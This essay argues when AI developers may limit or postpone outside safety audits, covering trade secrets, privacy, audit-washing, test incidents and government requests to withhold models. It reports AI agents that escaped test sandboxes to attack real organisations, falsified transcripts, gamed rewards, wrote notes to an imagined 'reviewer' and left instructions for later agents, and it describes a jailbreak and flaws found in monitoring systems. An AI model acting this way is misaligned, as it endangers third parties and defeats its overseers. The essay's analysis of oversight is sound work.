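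Defenders of the privilege also warn that companies will invest less if they can't keep their secrets. Wexler replies that protective orders preserve a secret's commercial value, and that openness might even encourage innovation. Natalie Ram goes further in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, arguing that well-designed tools can be produced without secrecy and that governments could support them with prizes and grants. Prizes and grants suit forensic software better than frontier AI, which costs vastly more to develop. Wexler's point about protective orders applies more easily to frontier AI.

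The comparison with court cases is imperfect. Evaluators may work with several developers and later take a job at one of them, so they are more likely than a defendant to carry a secret to a competitor. A confidentiality agreement is also weaker than a court order. But courts in patent cases often make a company show its source code to a competitor's side under a protective order, so even rivalry justifies only precautions, not complete secrecy. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and imposing a cooling-off period before they can join a competitor.

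Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, from nursing homes to financial statements, and found that every one gave auditors some access to confidential information. They conclude that protecting proprietary information is "not a proper response" to a request for access. This is a convincing answer to flat refusals, but it doesn't settle how much access auditors should get, because access varies so much between the schemes. Laboratories that certify children's products test the product, while financial auditors visit the company and read its records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition programs through a special interface, without taking possession of the models.

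### Weights, private data and dangerous information

A developer has an even stronger interest in protecting its weights, because it can't recall a stolen copy. This is a good reason to refuse to send the weights to an evaluator's servers, but not to refuse prompting, interviews or requests for documents, which don't expose them. Letting evaluators inspect activations on the developer's own machines poses some risk, but the developer can control what leaves its network.

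**Users' private data** also deserves strong protection, because it isn't the developer's to give away. Someone who asked a chatbot about an illness did not agree to let a stranger read the conversation. The privacy risk comes from records of real use, which evaluators don't need if they write their own test prompts. When evaluators do need these records, for example to see how often a safeguard fails in practice, the developer can remove names or search the records itself and share the counts. Privacy can't explain everything that developers withhold. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that the developers they studied shared no information about usage trends, although a trend over millions of conversations need not identify anyone.

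Developers have good reason to insist that evaluators keep dangerous information on secure computers and leave it out of their reports. A model without refusals may explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help attackers get around them. But these are mostly reasons to object to publication or careless storage, since a biosecurity specialist whom the developer has vetted can examine the model's answers without giving them to anyone else.

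### People inside and outside the company

Employees have an interest in not being named in a public report for a mistake that was really the company's. Interviews and internal messages could identify them, but evaluators can protect them by leaving out names. Audits also take up staff time, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose reducing this by appointing a company liaison to coordinate the audit.

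It is easy to mistake a company's own interest for that of its staff. Managers who decide whom evaluators may interview can spare a busy engineer, but they can also keep away one who disagrees with them. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, which found that the firm's audits had missed several major violations. The author blamed this partly on managers, who had screened the information and interviews beforehand. A developer can reasonably ask evaluators not to quote anyone by name, but it needs a much better reason to stop an employee who wants to talk to them.

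Third parties need protection from the tests themselves. An evaluator who gives a capable agent hacking tools, no safeguards and an internet connection could cause another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Protecting potential victims is about as strong an interest as any on this list, because they have no say in the test. It can justify postponing a test until the developer has isolated the system properly, but not withholding transcripts of tests that have already happened. Developers' own tests carry the same risk, and OpenAI's led to the Hugging Face attack. A developer that considers a test too dangerous for evaluators should therefore not run it in the same conditions itself.

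Developers also deserve fair treatment. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality, and inspectors in older fields have the same problem. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. An evaluator might also work for a rival, or hope to sell the developer other services. Incompetent evaluators do most of their damage by publishing false conclusions, so the natural protection is to give developers a chance to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to include this step, provided the company can't unduly influence the conclusions.

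A developer may reasonably object to a particular evaluator over a conflict of interest and say why, but this does not justify letting it choose evaluators freely. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' control over access let them favour research that was less commercially threatening. Familiarity can also bias an audit unintentionally. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, also cited by Raji and colleagues, found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

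Avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason to withhold information from evaluators. Harrington and Vermeulen report that developers withheld training data partly because of legal and reputational risks. If the risk is that an evaluator will discover wrongdoing, that is a reason to conduct the audit. A developer may reasonably worry, however, that a court in an unrelated lawsuit will demand the evaluator's notes. The developer and evaluator can agree beforehand how to handle such a demand.

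Much of the disagreement is about who has to give reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's rule of minimum necessary information may in practice leave evaluators to explain why they need each document. Like Chubbs, they would then have to justify requests for material they have not seen. The investigators at OpenAI could not have known that some agents had falsified their transcripts until they had the transcripts. The developer already knows what its files contain, so it is usually better placed to explain a refusal than the evaluator is to justify a request.

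### Is a narrow audit better than none?

When evaluators complain about their access, a developer can reply that if the law gives them no right to it, any access is a gift, and they have no grounds to complain about what the developer withholds.

A developer that chooses to invite outside evaluators can reasonably expect courtesy from them, and thezvi welcomed OpenAI's November assessments partly because nobody had forced the company to arrange them. But treating evaluators as guests overlooks the people at risk from the system, who are not the developer's guests. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. And a developer that lets evaluators examine only part of a system should not tell the public that they examined all of it.

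Narrow audits do find problems, and anyone who insists on full access or nothing gives up those findings. In March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, this turned up several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Another worry is that developers will stop cooperating. If a developer that grants partial access gets worse publicity than one that grants none, other developers may decide to refuse access. METR has admitted that this worry affected some of its drafting. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) shows how criticism can irritate a developer. After Apollo's head of research complained publicly about the scope of Apollo's access, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said he was disappointed by an attempt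 to influence decisions while talks were still open.

A developer may, however, keep working with an evaluator whose criticism irritates it. METR published its account of the gaps in the Hugging Face investigation in August, and OpenAI still included METR in the November round. That is only one case, and an unusual one, because OpenAI was under heavy political pressure and California had just sued it. Without such pressure, a developer might well have stopped inviting its critics.

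The danger on the other side is audit-washing, which Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu described in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). An audit with weak or unclear standards gives false assurance, and the company takes credit for scrutiny it largely avoided. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates. Its auditor reviewed the documentation for a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the results. Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little afterwards.

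The arithmetic of the previous section shows how this can do harm. Suppose a hospital will use an AI system only if the chance of a serious problem is below 10%. Before any audit, the chance is 30%, so the hospital declines. An evaluator then tests one of the three places where the problem could be and finds nothing, which lowers the chance to 23%. If the hospital understands that only one place was tested, it still declines. But if it mistakes this for a thorough audit of all three, it will think the chance is about 2% and buy a system it would have rejected without the audit.

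The same audit had about a 10% chance of finding a real problem (0.3 × 0.32), which the developer could then have fixed for everyone. So a narrow audit can help the developer's engineers but still mislead its customers, especially if they don't learn how narrow it was.

Evaluators have begun to deal with this in their agreements. Apollo Research secured the right to disclose its limits, known as meta-transparency, and Transluce said before starting that its access was not comparable to an employee's. An evaluator can also report that it could not reach a conclusion, which gives a company little to advertise.

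These remedies are weaker when few people read the report. A press release naming four respected evaluators will probably reach more readers than a paragraph on what they could not examine. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) also argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that audits led by industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts. Disclosure by the evaluator doesn't fully answer that concern, because a legislator may understand how limited a voluntary audit was and still treat it as a reason to delay a compulsory one.

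Fear of losing a developer's cooperation is a poor reason for an evaluator to keep quiet about the limits of its audit. That fear may justify accepting a small scope or raising a complaint in private first. But if the developer cooperates only if nobody mentions what it withheld, customers cannot tell the resulting audit from a thorough one.

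## When do safety and security justify postponing an audit?

Some audits can hurt people who have no part in them. In July 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that AI models had acted against real people or organisations on the internet during tests of the models' hacking skills, and both stopped the tests. A developer that cites safety as a reason to postpone an audit can now point to these incidents.

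### The tests that went wrong

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff soon found signs that a Claude model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off, and the company stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. A review of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. These runs involved a test environment from Irregular, a security firm that tests models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

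UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions by models on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had allowed internet access so that models could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within about an hour staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. Staff found no evidence of real-world harm, but concede that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

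Outside testing did not stop everywhere. Irregular paused the tests in which OpenAI's models had also reached the internet. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its terms for outside tests, including how it handles requests for internet access, but it announced no general halt and said it wanted independent testing to continue. Anthropic kept external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models on hold for "several weeks", as Reuters reported, and had resumed them by 31 August, when it published Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It gave no exact date, but the pause can't have lasted more than 39 days. (Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had not said when the external pause would end, which conflicts with both of these accounts.)

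Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out, ends the task and alerts a human. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. UK AISI is tightening its network controls, adding live monitoring, and checking that models can solve each task by the intended route. These are the organisations' first accounts of their own mistakes, and both planned to have METR review what had happened.

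### Harm to third parties

The July incidents show that a test can endanger outsiders, but the danger depends heavily on how the evaluator sets it up. Six break-ins occurred in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an audit of 1,500 runs would have about a 6% chance of causing one. In UK AISI's set-up, 10 of 122 runs included an unsanctioned action, so even ten runs would be more likely than not to include one. These figures are rough because the models and tasks differed, and because the institute's runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

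This reason applies only if the model can reach the outside world and do damage there. That is possible in a cyber test with an internet connection, but not in staff interviews or a review of old transcripts. Anthropic paused only cyber evaluations, which it considers unusually likely to cause such behaviour because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and are run thousands of times.

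The reason lapses once the evaluator has a test environment that the model can't get out of, or monitoring that will stop it in time. Anthropic now asks outside testers to do the following:

- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation;
- have the model try to break out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that the task is solvable, since models look for other routes when the intended one is blocked;
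- state in the prompt what is off limits;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

None of this should take many months. Anthropic wrote these rules and restarted external tests within 39 days. That is a single case, and a test that needs the open internet may take longer to secure, but a developer that wants three months should be able to explain why its problem is harder.

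In the meantime, the evaluator can work in an isolated environment. A model without internet access can't fetch the tools a real attacker would use, so the test may understate what the model can do, and the evaluator should note this in the report. The developer can also share records. Anthropic was in talks to give METR all the transcripts of its incidents and let METR prompt the models. METR could then study why the models behaved as they did without connecting them to a network again. But transcripts show only how a model handled the tasks it was given, so they can't replace new tests before a release.

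### Weak security at the evaluator

A developer may also doubt that an evaluator's computers can contain the model or protect it from theft. UK AISI's experience makes this a reasonable worry even about a well-funded government body. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

To justify a delay, though, the developer has to identify a weakness that matters for the planned test. It should also tell the evaluator about the weakness, since the evaluator can't fix it otherwise. And a fault at one evaluator is a poor reason to turn away another. Anthropic stopped all external cyber evaluations, not only Irregular's. This was sensible in the first days, when it couldn't know whether other testers had made the same mistake. Once a tester had checked its own systems and found them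 sound, there would have been little reason to make it wait for the others.

Fixing security problems at the evaluator could take a long time, but the developer can often avoid this delay by letting the evaluator work on the developer's own premises and machines, which it already trusts with the model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and that outside evaluators were also working inside the company by the end of November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. Vetting people and setting up accounts also takes time, but the developer can do both before there is a model to test.

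### A model that is still changing

Developers sometimes have a good technical reason to think that evaluators would learn little about next week's model by testing today's. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. An evaluator who received a checkpoint from those three days would have tested a version of the model that Anthropic abandoned.

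That evaluator might still have learned something important, because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to score well on honesty. The evaluator could later have checked whether the retrained model did the same thing more subtly. So developers can justify postponing the final verdict while a model is changing, but rarely all access.

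If the developer's own staff run safety tests every week and make decisions based on the results, the model is stable enough for outside evaluators to test too. Even if it isn't, evaluators can prepare on an earlier checkpoint, and only the last round of tests has to wait for the release version. That wait should end once the developer chooses a version to release. If the developer keeps changing the model until the day before release, it is responsible for leaving evaluators no chance to test the right version.

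### Staff who are busy with an incident

Responding to an emergency can be a reason to postpone an audit, but only if the audit needs the same people or systems. An engineer who is trying to shut out an intruder shouldn't have to stop and explain the network to an auditor. An attack on the company's servers may well justify postponing a test that runs on them, but it isn't an obvious reason to delay documents that the legal department could send.

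Emergencies of this kind have been short. UK AISI contained its incident in about an hour and spent the following hours and days working out what had happened. Anthropic identified its three incidents within a day of starting the search, notified Irregular and the affected organisations within four days, and published an account within a week. OpenAI let outside investigators into its offices nine days after it copied the message board its agents had used in the Hugging Face attack. A delay of a week or two will usually be enough. After that, the developer is probably repairing its systems or investigating the cause, which may justify keeping a particular test on hold but not refusing to talk to auditors.

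Large developers can also reassign staff when they want to, so they can spare one person to answer an evaluator's questions. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

The developer should preserve its logs from the first day of an incident, because evidence can disappear while evaluators wait. Outsiders also have the most to learn during an incident. If the developer lets them in only after finishing its own investigation, they may review its explanation instead of developing their own.

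Governments can also ask for a delay. The White House reportedly did so over British testers' access to new American models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Whether a developer should comply depends on the government's authority as well as on safety.

### The symmetry argument

According to the symmetry argument, a danger serious enough to stop vetted outsiders from testing a model should also stop the developer from training it further, using it inside the company or releasing it. A developer that stops only the evaluators either doesn't believe its own reason or cares about the danger only when somebody else creates it.

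Evaluators often test a model without its classifiers, while the public gets it with them, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents. A developer can therefore consistently sell the protected version while postponing tests of the unprotected one, because the product is less dangerous than the test. But to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, an evaluator needs to know what the model could do if somebody got past them. If that test has to wait, any new model release that depends on its result should wait too. Anthropic has written that independent evaluations of safeguards become more important as capabilities advance.

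Training and internal use are harder to defend in this way, because the developer's own staff may also use the model without the public safeguards. Developers usually reply that they have better controls than the evaluator, which can be true. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to reach outside systems.

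The reply fails if the developer's controls are no better in practice. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic's search found configuration errors that models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. According to Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed in its August report a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

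A developer with excellent controls may have reason to hold the test within them, but it has little reason to delay the test if evaluators can work there. It also can't cite its controls as a reason to keep out people who want to examine them. Until METR and Redwood Research found flaws in its monitoring system, OpenAI could have said in good faith that the system was better than anything an evaluator had.

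Anthropic did restrict its own work in the summer of 2026, as its August account shows.

| Work on unreleased models | What Anthropic did | Position on 31 August | What it required before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| External cyber evaluations | Stopped on 23 July, for several weeks | Resumed | Testers' commitment to the new practices |
| Internal cyber evaluations | Stopped on 23 July, briefly | Resumed | A classifier that blocks escapes, stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
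| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Paused for several weeks | Mostly resumed, with some environments still on hold | A similar classifier, and manual review or an updated classifier for the rest |

OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. So developers sometimes accept the symmetry argument even when it delays their own work.

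Anthropic was less consistent with outsiders who were not evaluators. *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking abilities but gave it to selected technology partners. By June it had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. At the end of August, it was still drafting safety practices for partners who used Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and it mentioned no pause in their access. Anthropic could fairly reply that partners looking for holes in their own software are doing something safer than running thousands of tests that reward a model for breaking in. But a developer that trusts 150 organisations with a model will struggle to argue that no evaluator is secure enough to have it.

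Some models are never released to the public, so an audit timed for release would never take place. Zvi notes that Anthropic planned to keep one model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, for internal use only. For such a model, the audit should inform the decision to start using it inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards this view. According to Mathur, he wants the law to require risk assessments before training and internal deployment, and to let regulators block both.

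The symmetry argument may show that a developer should halt training, internal use and release until a dangerous test can be made safe, but it can't show that the test should go ahead before then. Evaluators lose little by waiting during such a halt, because the developer isn't making the decisions the test was supposed to inform.

### How a pause should end

A developer with a release planned for 1 June might discover on 30 April that its test environment has a security hole. It could tell the evaluator that access will start on 15 May if the environment has passed a break-out test by then, and that it will explain what failed if it hasn't. It could also commit to delaying the release by as many days as the audit. Or it could say only that access will start when it is confident that testing is safe. Either statement may be sincere, but the evaluator can check on 16 May whether the developer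 kept to the first. The second sets no date, so the developer could delay access for a year without breaking it.

A developer that pauses testing because of a security flaw needs to set a date for restarting and make the restart conditional on fixing the flaw. The date gives people a reason to hurry, and the condition keeps the tests from restarting while the flaw is still a danger. The developer can extend the date if it explains why.

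In November 2026, Anthropic came close to this when it postponed some of its own work. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, and promised to extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. (Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but CNA and other reports tie them to training.) The delay had a reason and a minimum length, but it would end when Anthropic itself was satisfied. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. This condition is more concrete, but Johnson's report gives no date for it.

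The summer pause of external evaluations was worse in this respect. Anthropic gave neither a date nor conditions for restarting when it disclosed the pause on 30 July, and it published its requirements for testers only after the tests had resumed. The company could hardly have promised a date a week into an investigation, but by mid-August it could probably have published a provisional one. The pause ended fairly quickly, so an open-ended pause is not proof of obstruction. But until it ended, nobody outside the company could have distinguished it from one that Anthropic meant to prolong.

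### The release date as a reason

Developers may also say they would like a longer audit but the release can't wait. This is usually a weak reason because the developer chose the date. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. The EU code's 20 business days come to four weeks, less than the training delay the company accepted in November. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A developer that won't move a date for an audit is less likely to learn that something is wrong.

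Competition is the developer's best argument, because careless companies may take the lead if only the careful ones wait. Futurism reported that in February 2026 Anthropic argued that a developer that paused for safety while others carried on would fall behind in its safety work. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice.

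That is a strong argument for rules that apply to every developer. For a single audit, it mostly supports starting earlier. The developer can sign the contract, vet the evaluators and give them an early checkpoint while training continues, so that only the last tests have to happen between the end of training and the release. Investors also don't always punish a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading doesn't show that the delay caused the rise, or that delays have no commercial cost.

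A deadline is a stronger reason to postpone an audit when waiting would hurt somebody other than the developer. If attackers are already exploiting a hole in a public model, the developer should release the repaired version at once and let evaluators examine it afterwards. A contract that promises a customer a new model by 1 June is a weaker reason, because the developer could have insisted before signing that delivery depend on the audit.

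## May a developer withhold a model from evaluators because a government asks?

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations in the United States without first letting UK AISI test it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A developer does not choose to receive such a request, but it may still benefit from refusing access.

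### From Mythos 5.1 to the American reversal

Anthropic announced that only US organisations had Mythos 5.1 and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times, attributes this suspicion to an unnamed government source and adds that nobody had confirmed it.

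The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missed test in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. He also pointed out that the institute had done a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1. The letter is better evidence than the anonymous briefings, but the published extracts contain no explanation of why Anthropic limited the model to US organisations.

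On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico published its report two days later, and ITPro takes it to cover these models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security. Politico's sources were one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of the article. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. All three sources were anonymous. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

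The US official said that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either US authorities had finished reviewing Astra before British testers received it, or OpenAI had an exception, or OpenAI had ignored the policy. The public record doesn't show which, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic could also have shared Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The next day, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear from his speech whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The Indian Express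 notes that ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything else. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### How the US came to go first

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers promised to let governments test their models before release. Press reports in 2024 suggested that Britain's AI Security Institute had received little of this access, but it then began to get more. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the British institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. SC Media reported that the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and sent the results to the American institute.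 In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute.

Narayan told Parliament that the British institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All this testing was voluntary, and neither country claimed the right to test models first.

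That changed in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily offer their most capable models to the US government for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, describes the arrangement as an exclusive preview for the US government and adds that the order's threshold for covered models is classified. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had reported in May that some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block their release.

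Ten days after the White House published that order, the US government did use compulsion, issuing an export control order on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable is for general use, while Mythos lacks some of the safeguards. The government cited national security and a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both products for everyone in response. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one speaker said the company had received less than 90 minutes' notice. The minister replying for the British government said the British institute had tested both products before release, so the order came too late to prevent those tests.

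Britain asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and it later lifted the remaining restrictions. British testers were running Mythos 5 by late July.

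In a similar but milder case, OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. According to TechCentral, Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said that this degree of government control should not become permanent.

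### When a request is a good reason

A developer that obeys a binding order is not obstructing an audit, even if the order is a bad one. Anthropic could not lawfully have given Mythos 5 to British testers while the June order was in force and covered them. But an order to withhold a model from foreign evaluators doesn't require the developer to release it at home, so the developer can still wait until the missing test is done, or at least explain why it thinks the release is safe without it.

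The September request seems to have been weaker. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but Politico's account and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) both describe a request. A company can legally decline a request, but the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market three months earlier, and it would have been rash for Anthropic to assume that refusing would have no consequences. That pressure makes compliance easier to excuse, though not as easy as a legal prohibition would.

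Compliance could also have suited Anthropic. Minval Politika reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, a bad time for another dispute with the US government. Skipping one set of tests also saves staff time and removes a chance of unwelcome findings. These benefits don't show that Anthropic wanted to avoid the institute, and it had given the institute a preview of Mythos in April and both products in June, which suggests it didn't. A developer with a history of refusing evaluators would deserve more suspicion if it cited a similar request.

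What a developer does after a government restriction ends can help show whether it was reluctant to give evaluators access. The European Union's cyber-security agency began testing Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had promised it access, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *EU-cyberwaakhond mag nieuw AI-model Mythos gebruiken*. The American ban explains at most part of the wait. The two sides also spent months in hard negotiations over how far the agency could use the model, and the agency still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Either side could have caused those months of delay, but a developer can't use a government's request to justify any delay after the government has withdrawn it.

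Whether the developer discloses the request matters a great deal. OpenAI disclosed the request about GPT-5.6 on the day it limited the release, so customers and foreign governments knew who had asked for the restriction and could complain to the right party. With Mythos 5.1, British officials had to guess. A developer may have to keep the details of a national security request secret, but it can usually say that a government asked it to postpone a test, and for how long. If it can't say that publicly, it can tell the evaluator in confidence. Anthropic only hinted at a request when it mentioned coordinating with the US government, and on the available evidence it should have given the institute a plainer answer.

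Disclosure is especially important because the public might otherwise never learn that a test didn't happen. The British government told Parliament in January 2026 that it gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration also declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations from both left and right asked for its release.

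A time limit helps only if it leaves enough time for the second evaluator. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June, the US government takes its full 30 days, and British testers then need the EU code's four weeks. The developer would have to give the Americans the model by 4 April. If it does so on 2 May, the American review ends on the day of the release, and the British have no time to test the model before then, even though nobody has refused them access. Testing in parallel, as the two institutes agreed to do in 2024, would avoid this.

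The September request was reportedly meant to last until US testing was complete, but no date for that is known. The reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, a gap longer than the whole period in the executive order.

### Is one government's test enough?

A developer can reasonably argue that a missed British test matters less if a competent American body has examined the same model. ITPro reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable US organisations. CAISI has considerable experience, and repeating its work would add little.

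Two different tests would add more. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious problem, and each institute would catch such a problem 60% of the time. If one institute finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 15%. If both find nothing, it falls to about 6%, assuming that neither is more likely to miss a problem the other has missed. In practice their methods overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

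The British institute also has unusual resources. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government agency of its kind. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile published in The Star, describes how four of its experts used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused to give instructions for making anthrax, until it complied. Anthropic itself has written that sustained work with the two governments' testers lets them develop expertise and find more complex vulnerabilities, which is harder if one government's testers don't get to test a model.

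An American test is also of limited use to Britain if the US doesn't share the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI could still share its findings privately, as the British did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it did so promptly, Britain would have much less reason to complain about Mythos 5.1.

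### National security and risks that cross borders

The American argument for going first is about cyber-defence, because a model that is very good at finding holes in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't repaired them. The senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Every additional organisation with access is also another place from which the model, or a list of the holes it found, could leak. This risk applies even to a close ally such as Britain, whose institute's trouble in July showed that a careful tester can lose control of a model.

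This is a reasonable case for a short head start, but a weaker one for keeping British testers out until release, because they could work on the developer's own machines, under American supervision if necessary, and hand over any vulnerabilities they found. Excluding them also leaves a risk of theft. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the institute, told the Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

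Britain argues that American models can hurt people in other countries, who have no say in American reviews. Mint notes that models reportedly targeted an Australian government website during testing. A review meant to secure US systems may not cover what a model could do to a British hospital. Both countries use much of the same software, so American repairs may protect the hospital too, but only if the US government tells the software's makers what it found. Other allies have asked to take part in the process. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati foreign ministry official, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that including trusted partners would let countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

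If every government claimed an early test, a developer would face dozens of them, each with its own demands and risk of a leak. That is a fair objection to a universal right of access, but a weak reason to refuse a single institute that already had a working agreement with the developers and years of experience with their models.

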